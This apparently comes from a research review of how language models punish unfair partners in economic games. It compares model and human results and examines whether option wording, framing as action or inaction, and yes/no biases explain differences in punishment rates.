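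A dislike of being behind cannot easily explain the gap. Punishing narrows the model's deficit from 150 points to 126 in the second-party game, and its deficit relative to B from 30 to 6 in the third-party game. In both games the model gives up 6 points to narrow the deficit by 24, so a player who minds each point of disadvantage equally should be about as willing to punish in one as in the other. GPT-4o must have been reacting to something besides the size of the deficit, possibly the kind of offence, the identity of the victim, the risk of a counter-penalty or the word "penalty".

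Results from other models make a general aversion to the word less likely. DeepSeek-V3 punished in 90 second-party and 95 third-party trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 92 and 97. If the heading had any effect on them, it was small or hidden because they punished in nearly every trial. The gap was larger for some reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek-R1 punished in 79 second-party and 100 third-party trials, and o1 in 4 and 59.

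None of the ten models punished more often as a victim than as an onlooker, whereas human victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments punished about twice as severely as onlookers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because victims and onlookers in those experiments responded to the same offence, while the onlookers here saw a worse one than the victims did. The model experiment is worth repeating with the same offence for both roles, because neither a reaction to the word "punish" nor a general aversion to lowering payoffs would predict that a model would punish on behalf of others but not for itself.

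How the researchers recorded choices probably explains little of the gap. A program read replies that contained only "Option A" or "Option B", and GPT-4o identified the choice in longer ones, so warnings and digressions should not have hidden many punishments. The order of the options is a more serious concern, because punishment was always Option A. The researchers leave randomising the order to future work. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. A preference for the first option could have inflated the high punishment rates, though it can't explain why GPT-4o chose Option A so much more often in one game than in the other.

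The same ten models also played the ultimatum game, where some of the most punitive became lenient. Each model named the smallest offer out of 100 points that it would accept. The average was 10 for GPT-4o and 9.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had punished in every trial of the other two games. People usually reject offers this low. Rejecting an offer of 9 loses the responder 9 points and the proposer 91, so each point the responder gives up removes about 10 from the proposer. In the other two games, each point given up removes only 5. Gemini therefore punished every time in the games where each point removed less, but on average would have accepted ultimatum offers where each point removed more.

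One possible reason is that the models react to particular words, since this prompt describes rejecting an offer rather than removing points. But the ultimatum game is also the most famous of the three games, and the textbook answer is to accept any positive amount. Asking for a minimum acceptable offer instead of presenting an actual one may also matter.

Bin Tareaf did present actual offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. At one extreme, Qwen1.5-7B and Google's Gemma 2 rejected nearly all of them, including equal splits. Rejecting an equal split can hardly be a response to unfairness. At the other extreme, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer. In a second version, rejecting gave the responder a guaranteed 40 points, so self-interest and resentment both favoured turning down an offer of 10. Qwen3-8B still accepted every time. An aversion to rejecting would produce this behaviour, but so would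 a habit of giving the same answer whatever the payoffs. If it was only a habit, we can't infer anything about fairness, harm avoidance or any other motive from the model's acceptances in the ordinary game.

### Onlookers who punish more than people do

The largest of the five studies found that language models were harsh. *Outraged AI* compared 1,017 people with 4,068 model agents, 1,017 from each of four models. Each person and agent made 60 decisions as an onlooker after one player had divided 30 points with another. The divisions ranged from 15–15 to 20–10. The onlooker had 10 points and could spend points to wipe out the divider's earnings.

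All four models punished more than people did. The study compares odds, meaning the probability of punishing divided by the probability of accepting. The odds were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. The figure printed for DeepSeek-V3 doesn't match its own regression coefficient, so only the direction is usable. If people punished in 40 percent of comparable cases, their odds would be 0.67. Odds 11.7 times as high would mean a punishment rate of 89 percent, and odds 44.9 times as high would mean 97 percent.

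People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as the price rose. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. They punished far more at 16–14 than at 15–15, their punishment stayed high as the division became more unequal, and their choices depended less on the price. GPT-3.5 even punished more often when the price was higher. Punishment took all 16 points from a player who had kept one more than an equal share, and it left an onlooker who paid the top price of 9 with one point. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to lowering someone's payoff.

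The prompts may have encouraged the models to punish, however. Both people and models rated how they felt about each division before deciding whether to punish. When the researchers left out these ratings, both punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. Some of the models' excess punishment therefore came from being asked how they felt about unfairness. Each agent's prompt also described one of the human participants, including that person's score on a scale of sensitivity to injustice. Agents without such a description resembled people less. The same models might well punish less if they were given only the rules and payoffs.

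*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 54 people on nearly the same 60 decisions. The onlooker could accept the division and receive 10 dollars, or pay part of that sum to eliminate the divider's earnings. DeepSeek-V3 punished most, and the price had little effect on its choices. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also punished often, and the human average was close to that of the two GPT models. Two of the researchers also worked on *Outraged AI*, so the studies' agreement is not independent confirmation.

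One of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B, rarely punished, and neither the unfairness of the division nor the price of punishing changed this much. Indifference to fairness alone could explain this result, but not the model's behavior in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, where its rejection threshold was about a third of the money, which is within the human range. Either the model responds to unfairness only when it is the victim, or its answers depend on features of the prompts that have little to do with fairness.

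Zhou and colleagues tested the institutional interventions named in their title in a separate experiment, which had no punishment option. When agents learned that others received more recognition for the same good deed, or that they themselves bore a heavier burden, the stated willingness of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to help fell by 19 to 32 percent. This is a response to unfair treatment, but it is only a rating on a seven-point scale and is not aimed at whoever was responsible. Still, the result makes it less plausible that these two models give no weight to unfairness.

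### Comparing the wordings

The table lists the wording of the punishment option, its price, and the result. For *Outraged AI* and Bin Tareaf's study, the wording column gives each article's description of the choice, which may differ from the wording in the prompt.

| Study | Models | Wording of the punishment option | Cost | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Nine set-ups from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta | "Decide how many punishment or reward tokens to allocate to each agent" | 1 token removes 3 | 0.00 to 0.88 punishments per reward (people: 1.66) |
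| *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, second party | Ten from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba | "Remove 30 points from the counterpart", in a "Penalty phase" | 6 points remove 30 | 4% to 100% of trials (GPT-4o: 13%) |
| The same study, third party | The same ten | "Remove 30 points from Participant B" | 6 points remove 30 | 59% to 100% of trials (GPT-4o: 98%) |
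| *Outraged AI* | GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | "Punish" or "accept" | 0 to 9 of 10 points remove all earnings | More than people in all four models |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | "Punish: Pay $y to eliminate Player 1's earnings" | Part of 10 dollars removes all earnings | Frequent in four models, rare in Qwen2.5 |
| Bin Tareaf | Small open-weight models | Spending points to remove another player's points | 1 point removes 3 | At least once in a median 97% of runs, never in two models |

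Loaded words don't seem to be the main cause of low punishment, because the rows with "punish" don't have the lowest rates and the rows with "remove" don't have the highest. Zhou and colleagues used about the harshest wording in the table, with "punish" and "eliminate" in the same option and "reward" in the description of the alternative. GPT-4o still punished about as much as people did, whereas its 13 percent came with the milder "Remove 30 points". DeepSeek-V3 was the most punitive model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and it also punished in at least 90 percent of trials when the option was to remove points. Its only low figure is the ratio of 0.05 from the public goods game, where it had no free-riders to punish.

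So the word "punish" is not enough to stop these models from punishing. It could still make them less likely to punish without the effect being noticed, because a rate near 100 percent may barely change. The word penalty that cut Model B's punishment rate from 77 to 14 percent lowers *V*, the net value of punishing, by 3. If the same penalty lowers *V* from 8 to 5, the rate drops only from 99.97 to 99.3 percent, which an experimenter with 100 trials would almost certainly miss. The word may therefore have no visible effect when a model treats the offence as serious and the price as low, even if it could change the decision when *V* is close to zero.

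The reward option may matter more than any of the names. Of these six games, only the one that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran lets players respond to a low contributor by rewarding everyone else. A model that dislikes taking tokens from others can use rewards to leave free-riders with less than cooperators, without making anyone worse off. That would lower its ratio of punishments to rewards even if it gave considerable weight to unfairness. Act aversion would therefore fit the low ratios as well as a lack of players to punish does. But it fits the onlooker games badly, unless the aversion is weak enough for a clear offence to overcome.

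The comparison can't separate these possibilities, because no two rows with different wording are otherwise alike. Even the two games with the option to remove 30 points differ in much more than the heading. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a reworded prompt with new names for the two groups, but it kept the term "punishment tokens". The results also can't be averaged into one punishment rate for language models, because a ratio of punishments to rewards, a share of trials, a ratio of odds and a share of runs have no common scale.

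An experiment that renames the punishment option within a single game would work best with a starting rate that has room to rise or fall, such as o1's 59 percent in the third-party game.

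## Does renaming the punishment option change what models do?

No published experiment seems to have directly measured whether renaming the punishment option changes how much models punish. One experiment on models gave the same costly sanction four different names, but the published results show how much the models contributed under each name, not how much they punished. In an experiment on people, participants punished about half as often when the option was worded as reducing the other player's payoff as when it was worded as rejecting an offer, although economists treat both wordings as neutral.

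### People reject more readily than they reduce

Capraro, Halpern and Perc cite the ultimatum game result from Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017), *Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern*. They asked 400 Americans to imagine that another player had divided 100 dollars and offered them 25. Half of the participants could accept or reject the offer. The other half could pay their 25 dollars to reduce the other player's payoff by 75 dollars. In both versions, punishing leaves both players with nothing. Of those who could reject the offer, 41 percent did, but only 20 percent of the others paid to reduce the other player's payoff.

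A second experiment gave a similar result with real money. When 168 people faced a split of 2 dollars that left them with 50 cents, 39 percent rejected it and 24 percent paid to reduce the other player's payoff.

In both experiments, the rejection version said the players would "not receive" the money, while the reduction version said they would "lose" it. This was a flaw, because people tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain. When Eriksson and colleagues used "lose" in both versions with 200 new participants, the gap shrank to 32 percent versus 20 percent and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The word "lose" may explain some of the original gap, though probably not all of it.

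Across the three experiments, the odds of punishing were 1.9 to 2.8 times as high in the rejection version. Dividing the odds by the same factor would lower a punishment rate of 50 percent to between 26 and 35 percent. In the formula for *V*, the net value of punishing, this corresponds to a penalty of about 0.6 to 1.0, much less than the penalty of 3 that made Model B look indifferent to unfairness.

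The participants' reasons suggest why the wording mattered. In the first two experiments, 26 and 31 percent of those who declined to reduce the payoff said declining was morally right. Nobody who accepted the offer gave that reason. In the third experiment, participants whose option was to reduce the payoff were also more likely to say that it wasn't their role to punish.

Eriksson and colleagues then asked other people what they thought of someone who rejected a poor offer or paid to reduce another person's payoff. Two thirds interpreted a reduction as an angry attempt to punish, compared with 37 percent for a rejection, and people judged reduction to be less moral. The researchers suggest that turning down a poor offer is familiar from everyday life and the other person's loss looks like a side effect, while paying to reduce someone's payoff looks like direct harm.

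This complicates tests of the word-trigger explanation that replace "punish" with something neutral, because the new description can raise moral concerns of its own. For example, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* uses the option "Remove 30 points from the counterpart", which is closer to the reduction wording than to the rejection wording. If models react as people do, that option already discourages punishment. An experimenter who compared it with "Punish the counterpart" might find no difference because both wordings had lowered the rate, and wrongly conclude that wording doesn't matter.

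We don't know whether models react as people do. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the opposite pattern, since it always removed points but would accept very low ultimatum offers. However, those games differ in much more than wording.

The human experiments also changed more than a name. In the reduction version, participants gave up 25 dollars they already had, whereas in the rejection version they turned down money they didn't yet have. The alternative to punishing also changed, from accepting the offer to not reducing the payoff. The comparison is therefore about halfway between a rewording control and a payoff-equivalent reframing. The result would fit an aversion to actively lowering someone's payoff at least as well as an aversion to a particular word.

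### Changing a single word

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) changed only one word in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to allocate some money. Each of 567 people chose whether to take 50 cents or let a stranger have it. When the options were "steal" and "don't steal", 29.5 percent let the stranger have the money, compared with only 5.0 percent when they were "boost" and "don't boost".

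Choices differed significantly between "steal" and each of the five alternatives, but not among "take", "demand", "give" and "donate". The regression implies that about 15 percent gave up the money when the selfish option was to "take" it, so replacing "take" with "steal" roughly doubled that share. A second group of people rated how right or wrong each action sounded, and their ratings followed a pattern similar to the choices.

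People seem to expect this effect. In *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2022), recipients could choose the wording that the other player would see, and they chose "steal" more often than by chance.

It is unclear which of these words "punish" resembles. "Steal" names something that is wrong almost by definition, but punishment can be deserved, and the word might even make the option more attractive to a person who thinks free-riders should be punished. The word-trigger explanation holds only if harm-avoidance training has made the word unattractive to models, and that has to be tested on models.

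The name of the offence can also affect punishment. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) let people pay to punish their partner after each round of a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, a player spends 3 cents to remove 30 from their partner. Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others chose between "A" and "B", with the same payoffs. People punished defectors more often when defecting was called cheating, even if they had themselves defected in the same round.

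Other results on how naming the offence affects punishment are mixed. Mieth and colleagues cite two public goods experiments in which describing the decision as giving or taking had no effect on punishment, and an ultimatum experiment in which describing the proposer as "selfish" led to more rejections.

In the formula, a harsher name for the offence would probably raise *f*, the weight on unfairness, while a harsher name for the sanction might raise *b*, the penalty for a loaded word. If an experimenter rewrites a whole prompt in moral language, the two effects could cancel out. For example, if "cheat" added 1 to *V* and "punish" subtracted 1, the punishment rate would stay the same even though the model was sensitive to both words.

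### Four names for the same sanction

The closest test on models is in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, by Po Han Teo. Groups of four agents, all Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, played the ten-round public goods game of Herrmann and colleagues with the original endowment and price of punishment.

After each round of contributions, an agent saw what the other three had put in the pot. One version of the prompt then read "You may now punish any of them" and asked for 0 to 10 "punishment points" for each member. The other versions used "deduct" and "deduction points", "charge" and "fees", or just "assign points". Every version stated that each unit cost the agent 1 token and removed 3 tokens from the other member.

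This is a good test of whether the wording matters, because the agent learns exactly what the sanction does whatever it is called. The agent should punish less in the "punish" version if it is reacting to the word, and equally in both versions if it is averse to the act itself.

The results that Teo gives for each name are average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
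|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Teo concludes that the results follow no consistent order from mild names to harsh ones. "Punishment" did not lower contributions relative to "deduction", the word used in the human experiments. Contributions under the two names differ by about 1 token at 7 billion parameters and by less than half a token at the other sizes.

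At three of the four sizes, however, contributions were highest with "punishment", then "deduction", and lower with "fee" and "points". Perhaps the first two words make it clearer that the sanction is a response to bad behaviour. But the 7-billion model doesn't fit this pattern, the table has no margins of error, and it is easy to find some pattern in 16 numbers after the fact.

The names may also matter more than Teo's conclusion suggests. Adding the punishment stage, with the word "deduction", lowered last-round contributions by 0.5 to 2.2 tokens at these four sizes, whereas it raises them by about 12 tokens in people. Teo attributes the fall to the cost of the sanction, not its name. Yet at 14 billion parameters, contributions were 4.8 tokens lower with "points" than with "punishment", more than twice the fall from adding the stage. Either the name affected this model considerably, or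 contributions vary so much between runs that neither difference means much.

### Why contributions don't show how much the models punished

Even a perfectly consistent ordering would not have settled whether the word "punish" makes models punish less, because the table reports contributions, not punishment rates. Suppose agents punish at 40 percent of opportunities when the prompt says "deduction" and at 5 percent when it says "punishment". If they contribute about 10 tokens whether or not anyone punishes them, the table will show 10 in both columns despite the large difference in punishment. This is realistic because Teo found that the models hardly changed their contributions in response to earlier rounds.

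If punishment does affect contributions, the direction of the effect depends on whom the agents punish. In the main experiment, the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones, while the 32-billion model tended to do the opposite. More punishment would therefore probably discourage contributions in the 14-billion model and encourage them in the 32-billion model. Both models contributed slightly more when the option was called "punishment" than when it was called "deduction". The word "punishment" could have made the 14-billion model punish less and the 32-billion model punish more, or the differences could be due to chance.

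In the prompts Teo prints in an appendix, the name of the sanction appears only in the one for the punishment decision. The prompts for contributions don't mention sanctions. If the agents saw nothing else, the name could affect contributions only indirectly, by changing how the agents punished and therefore what everyone earned. The large differences at 14 billion parameters would then be evidence that the name changed punishment, unless they are noise.

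Teo also reports that the tendency to punish high contributors rather than low ones shifted substantially with the wording. This is the only result broken down by the option's name that concerns punishment itself, and it is about whom the models punished, not how often. It fits poorly with Teo's statement elsewhere that the wording did not cause the models to punish the wrong members. The word-trigger explanation also doesn't predict a change of target, because an aversion to the word "punish" should lower punishment of everyone.

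The program also recorded unparsed answers as zero punishment, so it would have counted any refusals set off by the word "punish" as leniency.

The models also all come from one developer and one generation, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Even a clear result for them might not hold for GPT-4o, whose low punishment rates are among those that most need explaining.

### Renaming the groups but not the punishment

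Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models strongly preferred rewards to punishments, and checked whether the wording of their prompts caused their results. They rewrote the public goods game as a "community project initiative" in which "community members" made "investments". They renamed the Sanction-Free Institution the Independent Group and the Sanctioning Institution the Accountable Group.

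The new names had little effect on Llama 3.3, which contributed 18.7 tokens on average with the original prompt and 18.8 with the story. It joined the group with punishment almost every time in both. OpenAI's o1-mini changed more, with free-riding falling from 69 to 46 percent of its contributions, but it joined the group with punishment no more often. The researchers conclude that the models' behaviour depends more on their strategic calculations than on the phrasing.

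This control is weak evidence about the effect of the word "punish", because the word is still in the prompt. The story still has agents assign "punishment tokens" and "reward tokens", and it introduces the punishments as "sanctions". If those words discouraged punishment in the original game, they could do the same in the story.

The story also added a hint about whom to punish. The researchers had deliberately kept suggestions about proper behaviour out of the original prompts, but in the new version members can assign punishment tokens "to those who don't invest sufficiently". A change in punishment could therefore have come from this hint rather than from the new names.

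The published comparison covers contributions, the choice of group and free-riding, but not punishment. It uses a single run of the story for each model, against five runs of the original. Llama 3.3 would have had little to punish anyway, because its groups had no free-riders.

### Option names in other games

In a game without punishment, option names can greatly change what a model chooses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen 2.5 models cooperated in 89 to 100 percent of rounds when the options were "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the researchers removed the name of the game or rescaled the payoffs. When the options became "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent. The effect was much weaker when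 the models reasoned step by step, because all three then mostly defected even under the original names. The researchers also found signs of the same bias towards "Cooperate" inside a base model, so post-training does not seem to have created it.

Other recent experiments vary the wording of games without measuring its effect on punishment. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) measures cooperation and payoffs under a standard, a moralised and a risk-based description of the same prisoner's dilemma. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prompt that replaces "Defect" with "Exploit the other person for personal gain".

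That last change could distort measurements of withholding. A player whose partner has just defected can withhold cooperation only by choosing the second option, and the new name makes both self-protection and retaliation look like exploitation. A model that avoids the option because of its name would keep cooperating with a partner who takes advantage of it, and an experimenter might interpret this as forgiveness.

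Some experimenters remove loaded names altogether. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) replaces the names of options with pairs of letters, such as J and F. The pair varies at random between trials and the order of the options varies between rounds, so a model that favours one letter or the first option won't consistently choose the same action. This is a sensible precaution, but without matching trials that use ordinary names, it can't show how much the names mattered.

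*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures costly punishment in the ultimatum game, using several versions of the prompt. But it averages the rejection rates over these versions, and the model always has to answer "ACCEPT" or "REJECT". Most models rejected more offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, so the rates could change even though the word "reject" stayed the same. A different word might still have raised or lowered the rates in every condition.

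No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to rename "punish", "reject" or "retaliate", leave everything else unchanged and report how often models punish. Such an experiment could be small. If the label "Punish Participant B" lowered o1's odds of punishing in the third-party game of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* by as much as the reduction wording did in people, o1's punishment rate would fall from 59 percent to between 34 and 43 percent. Two hundred trials with each name would usually be enough to detect that drop.

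A test that renames the punishment option would have to keep the name of the alternative the same. In *Outraged AI*, a model that doesn't punish has to "accept" the division, which may sound like approving of it, whereas o1's alternative was to "do nothing". A model might punish more in the first case just to avoid approving of something unfair.

The experimenter would also need more than one mild name. In Teo's experiment, "fee" and "points" are both mild, yet the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 3 tokens more with "fee" than with "points". If punishment varies as much between mild names as contributions did, a difference between "punish" and any one mild name could easily be due to something peculiar to that mild name.

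## Do models punish more when the same payoffs are presented as a different kind of choice?

No published experiment seems to have presented a model with the same unfair partner and the same final payoffs in two different kinds of choice. Indirect evidence suggests that the kind of choice would matter. In questions about helping others, four models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, and 99 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperates with a partner who has just defected, so it will leave a partner worse off when it can do so by withholding cooperation.

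Changing the form of the choice while keeping every player's final payoffs the same can distinguish an act-averse model, which avoids taking points from others, from one that is indifferent to fairness. If the new form doesn't involve taking points from anyone, the act-averse model should punish more, while the model that is indifferent to fairness should not. Renaming the punishment option can't separate these explanations, because neither depends on the name.

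A preference about final payoffs can't explain such a difference. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, *A* measures how much a player dislikes being behind. If a proposer keeps 8 of 10 points, the other player's score is 2 − 6*A* for ending with the remaining 2, and 0 if both end with nothing. A player with *A* above one third should therefore prefer that both get nothing, however the choice is presented.

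### An 8–2 split in five forms

A prompt can present the decision about the 8–2 split in at least five ways.

| Form | The model's situation | Choice that leaves the proposer with 8 and the model with 2 | Choice that leaves both with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The proposer offers 2 of 10 points | Accept | Reject |
| Allocation | The model picks the final division | (8, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Paid removal | The proposer holds 8 points and the model holds 2 | Keep the 2 points | Pay 2 to remove 8 |
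| Minimum offer | The model names the smallest offer it will take, and the proposer then offers 2 | Name 2 or less | Name 3 or more |
| Burning | The model holds 10 points and the proposer is about to take 8 | Let the proposer take them | Destroy all 10 first |

The final payoffs match in every row, but in the minimum-offer form this holds only if the proposer doesn't know the minimum and offers exactly 2.

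The forms differ in who brings about the result. When a proposer makes an offer, the model has to agree to it, so the two players produce the outcome together. In the allocation form, the model alone decides what both players get. In the paid-removal form, the model takes points that the proposer already has. In the burning form, it destroys only its own points, and the proposer's loss is a side effect. A model that names a minimum offer may never hurt anyone, because the proposer might offer 5.

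The forms also differ in what counts as doing nothing. In the paid-removal form, a model that does nothing leaves the 8–2 split in place. The allocation form has no such default. In the offer form, either choice could count as doing nothing, because accepting lets the proposer's plan go ahead and rejecting leaves both players with nothing, as they started. An experimenter who wants to study inaction has to state in the prompt what happens if the model makes no choice.

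The meaning of the model's choice can also depend on what the prompt says about the proposer's intentions. If the allocation prompt lists only the two divisions, nobody has treated the model unfairly and *u* is 0. A low punishment rate would then be unsurprising and could hide the effect of removing the harmful act. So the prompt has to repeat that the proposer chose the 8–2 split and could have chosen an equal one.

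People judge the same outcome more harshly when the person responsible could have been more generous, according to evidence cited in *Deterring Exploitation* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira, 2024). The burning form comes from the paper's own game, in which a proposer can take any share of the 1,000 yen that a responder has earned. In some versions the proposer could also give money, and in some the responder could destroy the proposer's money for free. Proposers took 54 to 61 percent on average when the game had one of these features or neither, and 36 percent when it had both. The researchers think that proposers expected harsher retaliation for taking when they could have given. These results are about people, and free retaliation changes the payoffs as well as the form, but the results show why a reframed prompt should keep the proposer's alternatives the same.

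### Turning a penalty into a missed bonus

Shifting the starting payoffs can turn a penalty into a missed bonus. In the second-party game of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, a model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from a selfish partner, which lowers its own total from 50 to 44 and its partner's from 200 to 170. The players could instead start with 44 and 170, and the model could have the option to grant a bonus of 6 points to itself and 30 to its partner. Granting the bonus would leave them with 50 and 200, while doing nothing would leave them with 44 and 170, the same totals as after the penalty.

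In this version, the partner misses a gain instead of suffering a loss, and the model punishes by doing nothing. Two more versions make these changes separately. One applies the penalty unless the model waives it, and the other gives the partner the bonus unless the model cancels it.

The table shows what two hypothetical models would do. Both have *k* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.06, as in the earlier examples. The act-averse model also has *a* = 0.1. The inaction-preferring model has no aversion to taking points, but it adds 3 to the value of whichever outcome follows from doing nothing.

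| Version | Starting points (model, partner) | Final points if the model does nothing | Final points if it acts | Punishment by the act-averse model | Punishment by the inaction-preferring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose a penalty | 50, 200 | 50, 200 | 44, 170 | 14% | 14% |
| Waive a penalty | 50, 200 | 44, 170 | 50, 200 | 77% | 99% |
| Cancel a bonus | 44, 170 | 50, 200 | 44, 170 | 14% if cancelling counts as taking, otherwise 77% | 14% |
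| Grant a bonus | 44, 170 | 44, 170 | 50, 200 | 77% | 99% |

A model that is indifferent to fairness and has no aversion to taking points or to acting would punish 14 percent of the time in all four versions. An experimenter who ran only the first and last versions would see a large rise in punishment for both models in the table, but couldn't tell whether the models disliked taking points or preferred to do nothing. The version with a cancelled bonus can help separate these explanations because it requires an action but takes nothing the partner already has.

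The bonus versions also replace a loss with a missed gain, since a model that punishes forgoes 6 points it never had instead of losing 6 from its own total. If models weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, as people do, even a self-interested model with no aversion to harm might punish more in the bonus versions. Comparing versions with the same starting totals avoids this problem.

### Models' preference for inaction

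Research on moral dilemmas has found language models that closely resemble the inaction-preferring model. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than 285 Americans did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes the materials as 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, the second of which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

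According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but on average 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. In one question, a person who hates a job that helps many people must decide whether to quit or stay. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* puts the bias that Cheung and colleagues found at 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people.

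A bias of this size could account for a very low punishment rate. Moving from 50 to 99.25 percent corresponds to a rise of about 4.9 in *V*, the net value of punishing. If making punishment the result of doing nothing raised *V* by that much, GPT-4o's second-party punishment rate would go from 13 to about 95 percent.

That calculation assumes that a bias measured in moral dilemmas carries over in full to a game about points, which is doubtful. GPT-4o nearly always chose to act in the third-party game, so any preference it had for inaction there was easy to overcome. The dilemmas may also be a narrow sample. *OMIT the Action* (2026) criticises Cheung and colleagues for using only 13 paired stories and few model families, and for choosing the stories unsystematically from research on people.

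Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot preferred inaction, but the base model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. So, at least in this model, the bias appeared after post-training. This bias may differ from act aversion, because a model that favours doing nothing would also be less likely to act when acting helps someone.

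### When "no" means punish

Cheung and colleagues found a second bias, towards answering "no". In the Reddit dilemmas, they asked about a behaviour and its opposite. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A model could therefore advise against both helping a roommate and not helping.

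In the ultimatum game, this bias towards "no" can oppose the preference for inaction. Suppose accepting counts as inaction because it lets the proposer's division stand. If the question is "Do you accept this offer?", a model rejects by answering "no", so the bias raises rejection while the preference for inaction lowers it. If the question is "Do you reject this offer?", the model accepts by answering "no", so both lower rejection. If each shifts *V* by 1 and the model would otherwise reject half the time, it rejects 50 percent of offers with the first question and 12 percent with the second, even though the payoffs and the model's evaluation of the offer are the same.

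An instruction to answer "accept" or "reject" removes the word "no", but "reject" is still a negative verdict, and it is unclear whether the bias concerns the word or the verdict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares yes-or-no questions with the same questions answered with A or B. In English, the yes-or-no form increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. This suggests that the words themselves matter, at least in the older models tested.

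*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the possible causes of this bias in ten more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The study presented 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values indicate a bias towards "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the answer for −0.21, though some of the data behind this estimate are missing. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference between the affirmative and negative verdicts.

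GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its overall pull towards "no" without reasoning was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A model like this might accept an offer because accepting is the affirmative answer. If the question were "Do you want to remove 30 points?", the same tendency would make it punish more. This tendency could therefore produce both low rejection and high removal in one model, even if the model were equally inclined towards both kinds of punishment.

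Huang also avoided fixed answers by having the models write in their own words what they would do, while other models recorded the decisions. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored. An experimenter could do the same with the 8–2 split, so that the model never had to choose between "yes" and "no" or between "accept" and "reject". This would not remove the difference between acting and doing nothing, which is part of the decision.

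### Withholding cooperation

Models can also punish by withholding cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models that played repeated games with options labeled by meaningless letters. In its standard prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated after each kind of move by their partner, across all the cooperation games in the experiment.

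| Model | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 responds to how its partner behaves, and it often chooses to defect, which leaves the partner worse off. If the partner defects again, the partner gets 5 points when Claude cooperates and 1 when Claude defects. An aversion to any choice that lowers another player's payoff would have to be weak for Claude to defect so often. However, an aversion to taking points that someone already has would not apply here.

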